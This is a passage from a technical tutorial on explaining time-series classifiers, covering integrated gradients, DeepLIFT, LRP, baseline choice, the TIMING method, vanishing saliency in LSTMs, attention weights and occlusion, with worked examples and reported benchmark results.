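$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d} = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha$$

The path for the small network runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in output. In the engine example, each pulse receives 0.5.

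Each score is a sample's share of the change between baseline and recording, and the shares add up exactly:

$$\sum_{t,d} \mathrm{IG}_{t,d} = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

This property is called completeness. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, though an LSTM translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Many users could easily check every map by comparing its total with the actual change in score.

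Methods that satisfy completeness can still split the credit differently. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley values, which average over the orders in which inputs can be added, assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective, but they also argue that a short list of desirable properties singles out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they derive the method from different sets of conditions.

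### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduces DeepLIFT, which also compares the recording with a baseline but needs only one backward pass. DeepLIFT computes every unit's value on both inputs. At each nonlinearity, it replaces the gradient with $\Delta y / \Delta z$, where $\Delta z$ and $\Delta y$ are the differences in the nonlinearity's input and output between the recording and the baseline. In the small network, raising $x$ from 0 to 2 lowers $1 - x$ from 1 to −1 and the rectifier's output from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in $x$ gives the full score of 1.

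The ratios also avoid sudden jumps. For an input of 10.1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ outputs 0.1. Gradient times input gives the input a score of 10.1, and DeepLIFT gives it a score of 0.1.

The price is that DeepLIFT scores can depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

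The two networks give the same output for every input. With $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$ and a zero baseline, DeepLIFT scores $x_1$ and $x_2$ as 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and as 2 and −1 in the other. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

A second problem is that DeepLIFT loses completeness when signals are multiplied together, as they are in LSTM gates. Ancona and colleagues show this with the product $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. For inputs of 3 and 1, the output is 2, but DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 2, so the total is 4. Integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, which sum to 2.

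Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score and hands it back layer by layer. In its ε-rule, unit $i$ receives relevance from each unit $j$ in the next layer in proportion to what it sent there:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, r_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i'} z_{ji'} + b_j$$

Here $z_{ji}$ is the value of unit $i$ times its weight, $b_j$ is a constant, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each step conserves relevance, apart from what the constants and $\epsilon$ absorb. Ancona and colleagues prove that this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinearities are rectifiers, so it also gives $x$ a score of 0 in the small network. LSTM gates need a separate rule.

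| Method | What a score measures | Total of the scores | Score of $x$ in the small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Effect of a tiny change in the sample | No fixed total | 0 |
| Gradient times input | That effect times the sample's value | Class score, if the network has only rectifiers and no constants | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Average effect of a tiny change near the recording | No fixed total | 0.02 with σ = 0.5 |
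| Integrated gradients | Share of the change from the baseline | Change in class score | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | Share of that change, passed back through the layers | Change in class score, unless signals multiply | 1 |
| LRP (ε-rule) | Share of the class score itself | Class score minus what constants and ε absorb | 0 |

### What is the absence of a signal?

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scores depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and has a class score near zero, such as a black image. Time series rarely have an obvious equivalent. The usual preprocessing subtracts each series' mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a value of zero represents the mean rather than an absence of signal.

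Suppose an appliance draws 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 watts. After normalisation the values are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 2. A baseline of zero now represents 2 watts, which the appliance never drew. The samples where it was switched off differ from this baseline, so they can receive scores. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, found such artefacts in DeepLIFT maps for ElectricDevices, a UCR dataset of power consumption.

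The opposite error, giving a zero score to a time step that matters, is harder to notice. Suppose a classifier recognises a stalled machine by a flat stretch at the mean of the recording. The all-zero baseline contains the same flat stretch, so $x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}$ is zero there and integrated gradients gives the stretch a score of zero, however much the decision depends on it. DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient times input fail in the same way. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad can still mark the stretch because they don't multiply by the sample's value. A high class score for the all-zero series is one warning sign of this error.

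A related effect appears in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests methods on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solution circles around two lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, integrated gradients gave all variables little importance near the centre. This follows partly from the method, since states near the centre barely differ from the baseline. The paper also notes that a mean state that never occurs may be a poor reference, but that an explicit baseline has the advantage of making clear which question the map answers.

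Several other baselines are possible, each with a cost:

- **Noise.** *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) compares zeros with random noise that has the mean and variance of the training data. The noise keeps the general statistics of brain recordings but destroys their temporal patterns. A flat stretch can now receive a score, but the score varies with the noise, so a stable map requires many draws.
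- **Real recordings.** Expected gradients averages the results over baselines from the training set. This needs more computation, and if the recordings are not aligned in time, it may compare the peak of one heartbeat with the pause in another.
- **A blurred copy.** *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a variant that blurs the input progressively. A blurred series keeps its slow trend, so evidence in that trend receives little credit.
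- **An earlier period.** *Interpretable Machine Learning for Traffic Congestion Prediction* (2026) used zeros, the mean and the previous week. Zeros generally gave the strongest scores and the previous week the weakest. Strength is therefore not comparable between maps with different baselines.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws many baselines from the path between one starting reference and the recording, to reduce noise in the maps. This can't help in the stalled-machine example if the reference is zero, because every point on the path is also zero in the flat stretch.

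Rezaei and Liu keep the method but change how the series is represented. Their "min-zero" version subtracts the minimum and stores it as an extra value, which an added layer uses to restore the original series for the classifier. For an appliance, zero then means "switched off" again. Because the extra value shifts the whole series, it tends to get a very large score. They leave it out of the map, so the remaining scores no longer account for the whole change in the classifier's output. Another version replaces each sample with its difference from the previous one. In an electrocardiogram, this concentrated the scores on the heartbeat. But any constant stretch becomes zeros, whatever its height, so the method would always miss the flat signal of a stalled machine.

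No baseline suits every series. For power consumption, zero in the original units is a sensible choice. Comparing several baselines, including one that is not flat, is safer when the classifier may be relying on flatness itself.

### Signed and unsigned scores

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input give signed scores, which show whether a sample counts for or against the class relative to the baseline. The sign of a plain gradient instead shows whether increasing the sample would raise or lower the class score. For example, if a sample is −0.5 and its gradient is −2, increasing the sample would lower the class score, but gradient times input gives it +1 because its current value supports the class.

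Many maps show only absolute scores, which help find influential samples but, as Ancona and colleagues point out, hide whether those samples are evidence for or against a class. The brain-recording study averages absolute scores over time to rank the channels, and *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) describes adding up magnitudes across time or leads. Averaging signed scores instead could make a channel with strong evidence in both directions look irrelevant.

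### TIMING and the dispute over signed scores

In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue that common tests penalise methods that give signed scores. These tests remove the highest-ranked samples all at once and measure how much the prediction changes. Suppose four samples contribute 3, −3, 1 and 1 to the classifier's score. Removing the two most influential samples changes nothing, because their effects cancel. Removing the two weakest lowers the score by 2, so a method that wrongly ranks those two first does better on the test.

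Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes the samples one at a time and adds up the changes:

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\rVert_1$$

$F$ is the vector of class probabilities, and $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the series without the $k$ samples that have the highest absolute scores. A higher sum is better. In the four-sample example, the same sum applied to the score gives 6 for the good ranking and 2 for the bad one. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) removes the lowest-ranked samples first, so a lower value is better.

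An experiment on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, supports their argument. Removing 10 per cent of the samples left 97.4 per cent of predictions unchanged when integrated gradients ranked samples by absolute score, but only 85.5 per cent when it ranked them from most positive down. This signed order also beat Extrmask, a method that learns which samples to hide, which left 93.0 per cent unchanged. Both rankings used the same scores, so only the treatment of signs can explain the improvement. By CPD, however, ranking by absolute score did best, at 0.342, against 0.248 for the signed order and 0.204 for Extrmask.

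CPD gives a high score to any order of removal that makes the prediction swing back and forth. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating positive and negative samples would inflate the score, and they rule this out. *TimeSliver* tests positive and negative evidence separately. For negative evidence, it masks the 2 or 5 per cent of time steps with the most negative scores and checks whether the predicted class's score rises, which tests the sign of the scores as well as their size.

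TIMING also introduces a new method of the same name, which changes the path used by integrated gradients. With a zero baseline, the usual path scales the whole series up from a flat line, so halfway along, a heartbeat has the same shape at half its height. The path therefore includes no inputs in which one stretch changes relative to the others, and the training data may not have included such faint signals.

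TIMING holds some stretches at their recorded values and scales only the rest. A point on the path is

$$z(\alpha; M) = \alpha\,(M \odot x) + (1 - M) \odot x$$

where $M$ is 1 for the samples that the path scales and 0 for those it holds. The held samples form $n$ random stretches, each in one channel. A sample's score is its value times its average gradient, where the average covers all points of the path and all random choices that scale this sample:

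$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,d} = x_{t,d} \cdot \underset{\alpha,\; M \text{ with } M_{t,d}=1}{\mathrm{mean}} \; \frac{\partial p_c(z)}{\partial z_{t,d}}$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of the predicted class. The program draws new stretches at each point of the path, so it needs about as many gradients as ordinary integrated gradients. It took 0.04 seconds per record on MIMIC-III.

Suppose that TIMING holds the other pulse in half of the draws for the engine score $\min(1, u_1 + u_2)$. In those draws the score is already at its maximum, so the gradient is 0. In the remaining draws each pulse gets 0.5 as before, which makes the average 0.25. If the score were $u_1 u_2$, so that both pulses were necessary, the average would be 0.75 instead of 0.5. TIMING therefore reduces the credit for redundant evidence and increases it for joint evidence. The two pulses' credits add up to 0.5 for the first score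 and 1.5 for the second, although the score changes by 1 in both cases. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that TIMING gives up completeness.

The method accounts for "temporal order" only by keeping neighbouring samples together in random stretches, which don't follow the shapes in the signal. The formula still multiplies by $x_{t,d}$, so a flat stretch at zero scores zero.

Jang and colleagues compared TIMING with 13 other methods on six real datasets. The main classifier was a GRU, a recurrent network with fewer gates than an LSTM. The table shows CPD for 10 per cent of the samples, with zeros or averages as replacements.

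| Dataset | Time steps × channels | Integrated gradients, zeros | TIMING, zeros | Integrated gradients, averages | TIMING, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, deaths in intensive care | 48 × 32 | 0.549 | 0.597 | 0.243 | 0.250 |
| PAM, physical activities | 600 × 17 | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Boiler, simulated valve faults | 36 × 20 | 0.752 | 1.578 | 0.759 | 1.259 |
| Epilepsy, brain recordings | 178 × 1 | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.057 |
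| Wafer, chip production | 152 × 1 | 0.500 | 0.674 | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| Freezer, power demand | 301 × 1 | 0.405 | 0.409 | 0.405 | 0.409 |

The gains are large for Boiler and Wafer but negligible for Freezer, where the standard error is about 0.11. Wafer and Freezer have the same results for both replacements, as expected if normalisation had already made the average zero.

On MIMIC-III, with 50 samples removed, TIMING raised CPD from 0.342 to 0.366 for the GRU, from 0.925 to 1.173 for a convolutional network and from 0.103 to 0.109 for a transformer. Holding random single samples fixed, instead of stretches, raised the GRU's CPD to 0.354, so only about half of its small gain comes from holding neighbouring samples together.

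TIMING did less well on Switch-Feature, an artificial dataset in which the informative samples are known. Its area under the recall curve was 0.434, compared with 0.851 for ContraLSP, another method that learns what to hide. Jang and colleagues reply that a classifier need not use every informative sample. That is true, but the low score could also mean that TIMING missed samples the classifier did use.

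### Paths through real data

*Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025), a successor to TIMING, explains why a prediction changes during continuous monitoring, for example when a patient's estimated risk rises from one hour to the next. Its method, SWING, replaces the zero baseline with the window of data one step earlier and runs the path through recorded windows. Because each part of the path moves every position from one recorded value to the next, a long flat stretch still gets no credit. This baseline is also unavailable when a recording has no earlier data.

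They also found that zeros distort CPD. For one LSTM and one set of SWING scores on MIMIC-III, CPD (in thousandths) was 28.12 with zeros, 14.85 with averages and 12.98 with the last value carried forward. The series with zeros were by far the least realistic according to a generative model. This weakens the earlier results for TIMING, most of which used zeros both in the path and in the test. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) also objects to querying classifiers with unrealistic inputs.

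With values carried forward, SWING reached a CPD of 23.87. Three methods that scored far worse than TIMING in the earlier MIMIC-III test now scored better: WinIT with 19.64, TimeX with 16.99 and Extrmask with 16.66, against 14.99 for TIMING and 13.42 for integrated gradients. The replacement may not be the only reason, because the network and the task also changed. On CPP, where lower is better, TIMING's 31.22 was close to WinIT's 29.22 and much better than TimeX's 50.34.

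A realistic path does not remove every difficulty, because a gradient always describes a hypothetical change to one sample. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading. The models $x_2$ and $x_2 + 5(x_1 - x_2)$ then give the same output on every real recording, but the gradient for sensor 1 is 0 in the first and 5 in the second. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tested a similar pair of models with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and a temporal variant of integrated gradients. All four gave a nonzero score to a variable that made no difference on real data, which the paper counts as a failure. This is a failure if the map should explain decisions on real recordings. But an engineer who wants to know what would happen if sensor 1 broke would want to see that score, because the second model uses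 the sensor.

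## Why do maps of recurrent networks fade towards the start of the sequence?

An LSTM computes its class scores from the last hidden state, so the gradient for an early sample has to pass back through every later time step and usually shrinks on the way. The map is then strong at the end of the recording and blank at the start, wherever the signal lies. Researchers call this vanishing saliency. A blank start is correct, however, if the last hidden state retains no information from the start of the recording.

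### How the gradient shrinks

Along the memory path, from one cell state to the next, a small change at step $t$ reaches the last step multiplied by all the forget gates in between:

$$\frac{\partial c_T}{\partial c_t} = f_{t+1} \odot f_{t+2} \odot \dots \odot f_T$$

If a memory cell's gate stays at 0.9, about 0.5 per cent of the gradient is left after 50 steps, compared with about 60 per cent if it stays at 0.99. Each cell has its own gates, so one network can contain some cells that keep information for only a few steps and others that keep it for a whole recording.

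Ismail and colleagues, who described vanishing saliency in 2019, approximate the effect of one hidden state on the next as

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2(c_t)\big) \odot f_t$$

and multiply these terms over all the steps. This overstates the decay along the memory path. The formula applies the output factor $o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2(c_t))$ at every step, but content that stays in the memory passes through the output gate only once, at the end. With an output factor of 0.5 and a forget gate of 0.99, the approximation leaves about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the gradient after 50 steps. The memory path actually leaves 0.5 × 0.605, or about 0.30. By the approximation, even an LSTM that never forgets would have a blank map.

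Ismail and colleagues are still right that the forget gate controls the decay along this path. But the gradient can also travel through the weight matrices that connect each hidden state to the next step's gates. They drop those terms because the terms vanish over many steps if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is below 1, but training does not guarantee that it will be.

### Remembering without a gradient

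Forget gates shrink the stored content as well as the gradient. If a cell stores the value 1 and its forget gate stays at 0.9, only 0.005 remains 50 steps later, so the early sample has almost no influence and a low score is correct.

The gradient can also vanish while the memory stays intact. A recurrent unit without gates is enough to show this:

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

A strong positive pulse pushes the unit to about 0.96, where it stays after the pulse because tanh(2 × 0.96) is again about 0.96. A negative pulse leaves it at −0.96, so the unit works like a switch that stores the sign of the pulse. But each further step multiplies the gradient by about 0.17, since a slightly stronger pulse would leave the unit at the same value. After ten steps, only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the gradient is left. The blank map correctly shows that a tiny change to the pulse makes no difference, but erasing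 the pulse would change the output completely. The connections between an LSTM's hidden state and its gates can form a similar switch.

Integrated gradients solves this problem in principle, because with a baseline of zero, completeness means that the pulse gets the full 0.96. In practice, nearly all of the gradient lies at the very start of the path, where the pulse is still small, so a numerical sum can miss it. For a pulse of height 3 followed by ten zeros, summing over the midpoints of 50 equal steps gives less than 0.001. Comparing the total with the actual change in output reveals the error. Sharp switches like this may be one reason the LSTM translation model mentioned earlier needed up to 1,000 points.

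### Blocks of signal in noise

Ismail and colleagues tested the effect on artificial recordings of Gaussian noise with 100 time steps and 100 channels. They added 1 to a block of samples in one class and subtracted 1 from it in the other. The block lay in the first 30 steps, between steps 30 and 70, or in the last 30. Their maps show the absolute value of the plain gradient, $R_i$, and they scored each map by its overlap with the input:

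$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

The table gives accuracy and overlap for each network. The pooled and attention networks combine hidden states or inputs from many time steps.

| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 50.7%, 0.000 | 53.2%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.013 |
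| LSTM, maximum of hidden states | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM, mean of hidden states | 99.9%, 0.007 | 100%, 0.038 | 99.9%, 0.033 |
| LSTM, attention over hidden states | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM, input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

When the block was early in the sequence, the ordinary LSTM did barely better than chance. It had not learned to use the block, perhaps because the error signal in training shrinks along the same path as the gradient used for the map. An empty map may therefore be correct. The same applies to three other datasets with scattered or moving blocks, where the LSTM's accuracy was between 49 and 52 per cent.

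With the block in the middle, the LSTM was right 98.6 per cent of the time. Everything outside the block is noise, so the network must have used the block, yet the overlap was still 0.000. This score compares the map with the whole input, noise included, and it changes if you multiply the map by a constant. A map with the right shape but tiny values would also score close to zero, so the score alone does not prove that the map marks the wrong place. The example map for a middle block is stronger evidence, because it shows importance only in the last few steps, which contain only noise.

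The bidirectional LSTM surprisingly fails on early blocks, even though its backward pass processes them last. It may fail because the final layer uses both directions' outputs at the last position, where the backward pass has processed only one time step.

Ismail and colleagues also turned images of the handwritten digits 1, 6 and 7 into series by feeding the network one row of pixels at a time. The distinctive features of a 7 are in the early rows, and those of a 6 are in the middle and later rows. The LSTM's maps faded towards the early rows for all three digits. They compared the maps by eye, without a score.

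### Brain scans

Brain scans provide the best evidence that the map misses what the model uses. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a person was gambling or doing a memory task from the activity of 360 brain regions. Each recording had 38 time steps of the task followed by 10 of rest. Networks trained on the rest periods alone did no better than chance, so accurate networks had to be relying on the task steps.

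More than 70 per cent of the LSTM's top-scoring samples nevertheless fell in the rest period, which makes up only 21 per cent of the recording. Removing the top 10 per cent of samples in the LSTM's own map lowered its accuracy by 2 per cent, while removing the samples ranked highest in the map of the network with input-cell attention lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 6 per cent. The other network's map was thus better than the LSTM's own map at locating the evidence that the LSTM used.

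The high scores at rest may still be accurate gradients. The last samples have the shortest path to the output, so altering them can change the class score even though they carry no information about the task. The experiment covers one pair of tasks, 183 test subjects and only the plain gradient, so the size of the effect in other settings is uncertain.

### Input-cell attention

Input-cell attention gives the gradient a shorter path. At each time step, the LSTM receives weighted averages of all the samples so far instead of only the current ones:

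$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^{\top})\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

The matrix $X_t$ has one row for each time step up to $t$. The learned matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ produce several sets of weights, and the softmax makes each set add up to 1. Each row of $M_t$ is an average of the rows of $X_t$, weighted by one of these sets. In the experiments, Ismail and colleagues averaged the rows of $M_t$ again, so the LSTM still received one number per channel. At the last step the average covers the whole recording, and the gradient can reach any sample without passing through the LSTM's memory.

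Conference reviewers of the paper by Ismail and colleagues doubted that this solves the problem. One objected that the method only adds attention to the inputs, while the LSTM still has the same vanishing gradient. Another asked whether attention would work just as well without the LSTM. The objection matters to anyone who must explain an LSTM already in use, because the new map describes a new network. As the brain scans show, that map can help choose which samples to test in the old network, but it can't replace a map of the old network. For anyone still choosing a network, clearer maps are a good reason to consider input-cell attention.

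Ismail and colleagues responded by applying attention only at the last ten steps. The map reached further back than the ordinary LSTM's but still faded towards the start. They concluded that the network needs attention at every step. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea of a direct path, since attention at the final step alone should connect every sample to the output. The reviewer suspected that the sudden change in the inputs had disturbed the LSTM.

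Input-cell attention also performed unevenly. When blocks appeared at different places in different recordings, its accuracy was 77.6 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for attention over hidden states. Combining the two kinds of attention raised the overlap for early blocks from 0.048 to 0.124 but lowered it to 0.014 for middle and late ones. This may be because each sample enters the average at every later step, so early samples are counted many more times than late ones, which would bias the map towards the start.

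### Changing the training instead

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, leave the LSTM's structure alone and change how it learns. During training, they replace the samples with the lowest gradients by random values, which gives an altered series $\tilde{X}$, and penalise any change in the predicted probabilities $p$:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(X) \,\|\, p(\tilde{X})\big)$$

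The second term measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If an early sample matters but has a small gradient, replacing it changes the prediction and raises the loss. Training therefore favours networks whose gradients better reflect which samples affect their predictions.

On recordings with early, middle and late blocks, this removed the LSTM's bias towards the end, but it didn't make the maps reliable in general. The same paper tested six gradient methods on the ten artificial datasets of *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). For all six, the LSTM's maps were less precise than a random ranking, with or without the new training. Integrated gradients came closest, and the new training improved its precision from 0.083 below random to 0.024 below. When the LSTM had input-cell attention, the precision of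 integrated gradients was 0.188 above random after ordinary training and 0.245 above after the new training.

### Relevance propagation through the gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs a separate rule for LSTM gates because they multiply signals, and there is no obvious way to divide credit for a product between its factors. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, it is unclear how much of the resulting 2 to attribute to the gate.

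Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared several rules for dividing relevance between the factors of a product. They trained 50 very small LSTMs to add two numbers hidden in a sequence and 50 to subtract the second from the first. Relevance should rise with the first number and, in subtraction, fall with the second. They also removed up to three words from film reviews in order of relevance and measured how much accuracy fell. In the last column of the table, 0 is the effect of removing random words, and 100 is the effect of removing words in the order found by blanking out each one in turn.

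| Method | Correlation with first number (subtraction) | Correlation with second number (subtraction) | Effect of removing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, gate receives nothing | 0.985 | −0.993 | 97 |
| LRP, proportional shares | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15 |
| LRP, equal shares | 0.077 | −0.289 | −3 |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 66 |

Assigning no relevance to the gate worked best. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) uses the same rule, which treats a gate as a weight that changes from step to step. LRP and gradient times input also gave different results on the reviews, although they give the same results in networks whose only nonlinearities are rectifiers.

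The arithmetic sequences were only 13 or 14 steps long, so they hardly tested whether relevance fades. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) analyse a simplified LSTM in which new memory content depends only on the current input. Under the LRP rule that assigns no relevance to gates, the relevance of an early step contains the same product of forget gates as the gradient, so it fades too. Suppose a cell adds 1 to its memory at each of three steps and has a forget gate of 0.5. Its final memory is 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75, and LRP assigns relevance to the three steps in the same proportions as these terms. The fading is correct in this example because it matches how much of each input remains in memory.

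The rule can also miss an event entirely. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM on a game in which coins counted only after the player had picked up a money bag. The network used the bag to open the input gate for later coins. When gates received no relevance, the bag received none either. Proportional and equal shares did give the bag relevance, but no single rule worked in all of these tests. In a time series, a calibration pulse that makes the network start using later input could disappear from the map in the same way.

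Arras and colleagues describe an LSTM with its forget gate fixed at 1, as does *RUDDER* (2018), which uses LSTMs to trace a delayed reward back to earlier actions. Nothing in the memory decays, so early and late inputs can receive equal credit. But *RUDDER* warns that inconsistencies can still arise if the network uses its gates but they receive no relevance. Fixing the gate also produces a different network, which may need more memory cells to do the same job. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) extends the method by multiplying normalised relevances along paths through LSTM cells, so that any group of units can receive a score.

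### Pooling over hidden states

Another way to shorten the path is to average all the hidden states before the final layer. In the results for blocks of signal, this let the LSTM learn the early block almost perfectly, but the overlap score was only 0.007. Forget gates can't explain this low score, because the average connects every hidden state directly to the output. However, averaging over 100 steps divides each direct gradient by 100, and the overlap score penalises small values. Taking the maximum instead can leave much of a long block unmarked, because each hidden unit passes the gradient back only from the step where it peaked.

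Averaging also allows a calculation like the class activation map, since each hidden state contributes an exact share of the class score. But a hidden state can depend on everything up to its time step, whereas a value in the fully convolutional network depends on only 14 samples. Suppose a cell switches on when it detects an engine pulse at step 40 and stays on until step 200. All the steps from 40 to 200 then receive a share, although the pulse was brief. The shares therefore mark the steps at which the network stores the evidence, which can continue long after the evidence appeared in the input.

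### Attention weights as explanations

Many recurrent classifiers replace the plain average with a weighted one:

$$S_c = b_c + w^c \cdot \sum_t a_t h_t$$

The attention weights $a_t$ are positive and add up to 1, so they can be drawn over the signal like a relevance map, but they leave out the values they multiply. If two steps have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and $w^c \cdot h_t$ is 0 for the first and 5 for the second, the first adds nothing to the class score despite its larger weight, while the second adds 1. The weights are also the same for every class and can't show evidence against a label. Arras and colleagues favour methods such as LRP partly because these take all the layers into account and can explain a particular class. Ismail (2022), in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series*, calls the use of attention values as explanations debatable.

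Tests of attention weights on time series have given mixed results. In *TSEM*, Pham, Kuestenmacher and Ploeger (2022) compared the attention weights of several recurrent classifiers with activation maps of convolutional ones on arm gestures recorded by an accelerometer. In one test, they started from an empty series and restored the samples in order of importance. The weights of the recurrent network RETAIN scored about 0.5, roughly four times as much as the maps of the convolutional network XCM. In another, they used the weights or maps to mask the series and measured the change in the prediction. The weights of STAM, a recurrent network with the same accuracy as XCM, were among the least faithful. These scores can't isolate the value of attention weights, because they compare whole networks whose accuracy ranged from 37.5 to 83.1 per cent, but they do show that a network's attention weights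 aren't necessarily a faithful map.

### Plots of hidden units

A plot of a hidden unit over time shows when its value changes. Ismail's dissertation describes several tools built on this idea. LSTMVis, for example, takes a pattern in the hidden states and searches for similar ones elsewhere. A method by Hasani and colleagues ranks individual cells by their contribution to the output.

Such plots can show a memory that the gradient doesn't. In the switch described earlier, the unit's value jumps to about 0.96 at the pulse and stays there, while the plain gradient for the pulse is almost zero. The jump doesn't prove that the label depends on the pulse, because the final layer may give that unit no weight, or another unit may hold the same information. To find out, one can set the unit to zero from the pulse onwards and see whether the label changes.

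## What can be learned by hiding parts of the sequence?

The recurrent switch described earlier retains a pulse even though the gradient with respect to that pulse is almost zero. If you replace the pulse with zeros and run the switch again, its final value falls from 0.96 to 0. Occlusion applies this test to each part of a series in turn. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on both convolutional and recurrent networks, including those whose internals the user can't inspect. The result depends heavily on how much of the series you hide at once and what you replace it with.

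### Occlusion

For a window $w$ of samples, the occlusion score is the drop in the class score when a filler $r$ replaces the window:

$$O_c(w) = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{w \leftarrow r})$$

A positive score means the window supported the class. Scoring a series of 200 time steps cut into 20 windows requires 21 runs of the model, one for each window and one for the original series.

An example with the filter −1, 2, −1 shows how much the filler matters. Suppose the class score is the sum of the filter's feature map after the rectifier, so the series 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 has a score of 6. The table gives the drop in score when one time step is hidden.

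| Filler | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the series (0.6) | −1.2 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Interpolation between neighbours | 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 |

Filling with the mean creates small bumps at steps 1 and 5. The filter detects them, so the map shows evidence against the class where the recording contains nothing. Interpolation at step 2 turns the sudden rise before the spike into a slope, which weakens the filter's response. Filling with values from another series can make the spike seem irrelevant. If the other series is 0, 0, 0, 3, 0 and supplies steps 3 and 4, the class score stays at 6.

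The window's length changes the map too. If zeros replace the hidden values and the window is three steps long, every possible window in this series contains the spike, so every step gets the same score. A window that is too short can miss a pattern the classifier relies on. If a classifier can recognise a ten-step plateau from any five of its samples, hiding one sample has no effect, and the drop appears only once the window covers at least six.

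*Explaining the Predictions of Any Time Series Classifier* (Mujkanovic, 2019) compares five ways to replace the hidden parts of a series. Noise adds peaks and slopes that a model may treat as information. The average of all series at each time step preserves the rough course of the signal but can introduce the typical shape of the most common class. Zeros cause large jumps if the data lie far from zero. Mujkanovic prefers a single overall mean, although it almost always leaves sharp edges.

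As a sixth option, *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) takes the filler from a randomly chosen series. The scores then show how the classifier tells the two series apart, which may leave out some of the evidence for the original label. Because a single series may be unusual or too similar to the original, the method averages over several.

### When either of two pulses is enough

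Suppose an engine classifier gives "faulty" a score of 1 if it detects at least one of two pulses, and 0 otherwise. When both pulses are present, hiding just one leaves the score at 1, so each gets an occlusion score of zero. If the classifier instead needs both pulses, hiding either one lowers the score by 1. The two occlusion scores then add up to 2, twice the drop from hiding both pulses together.

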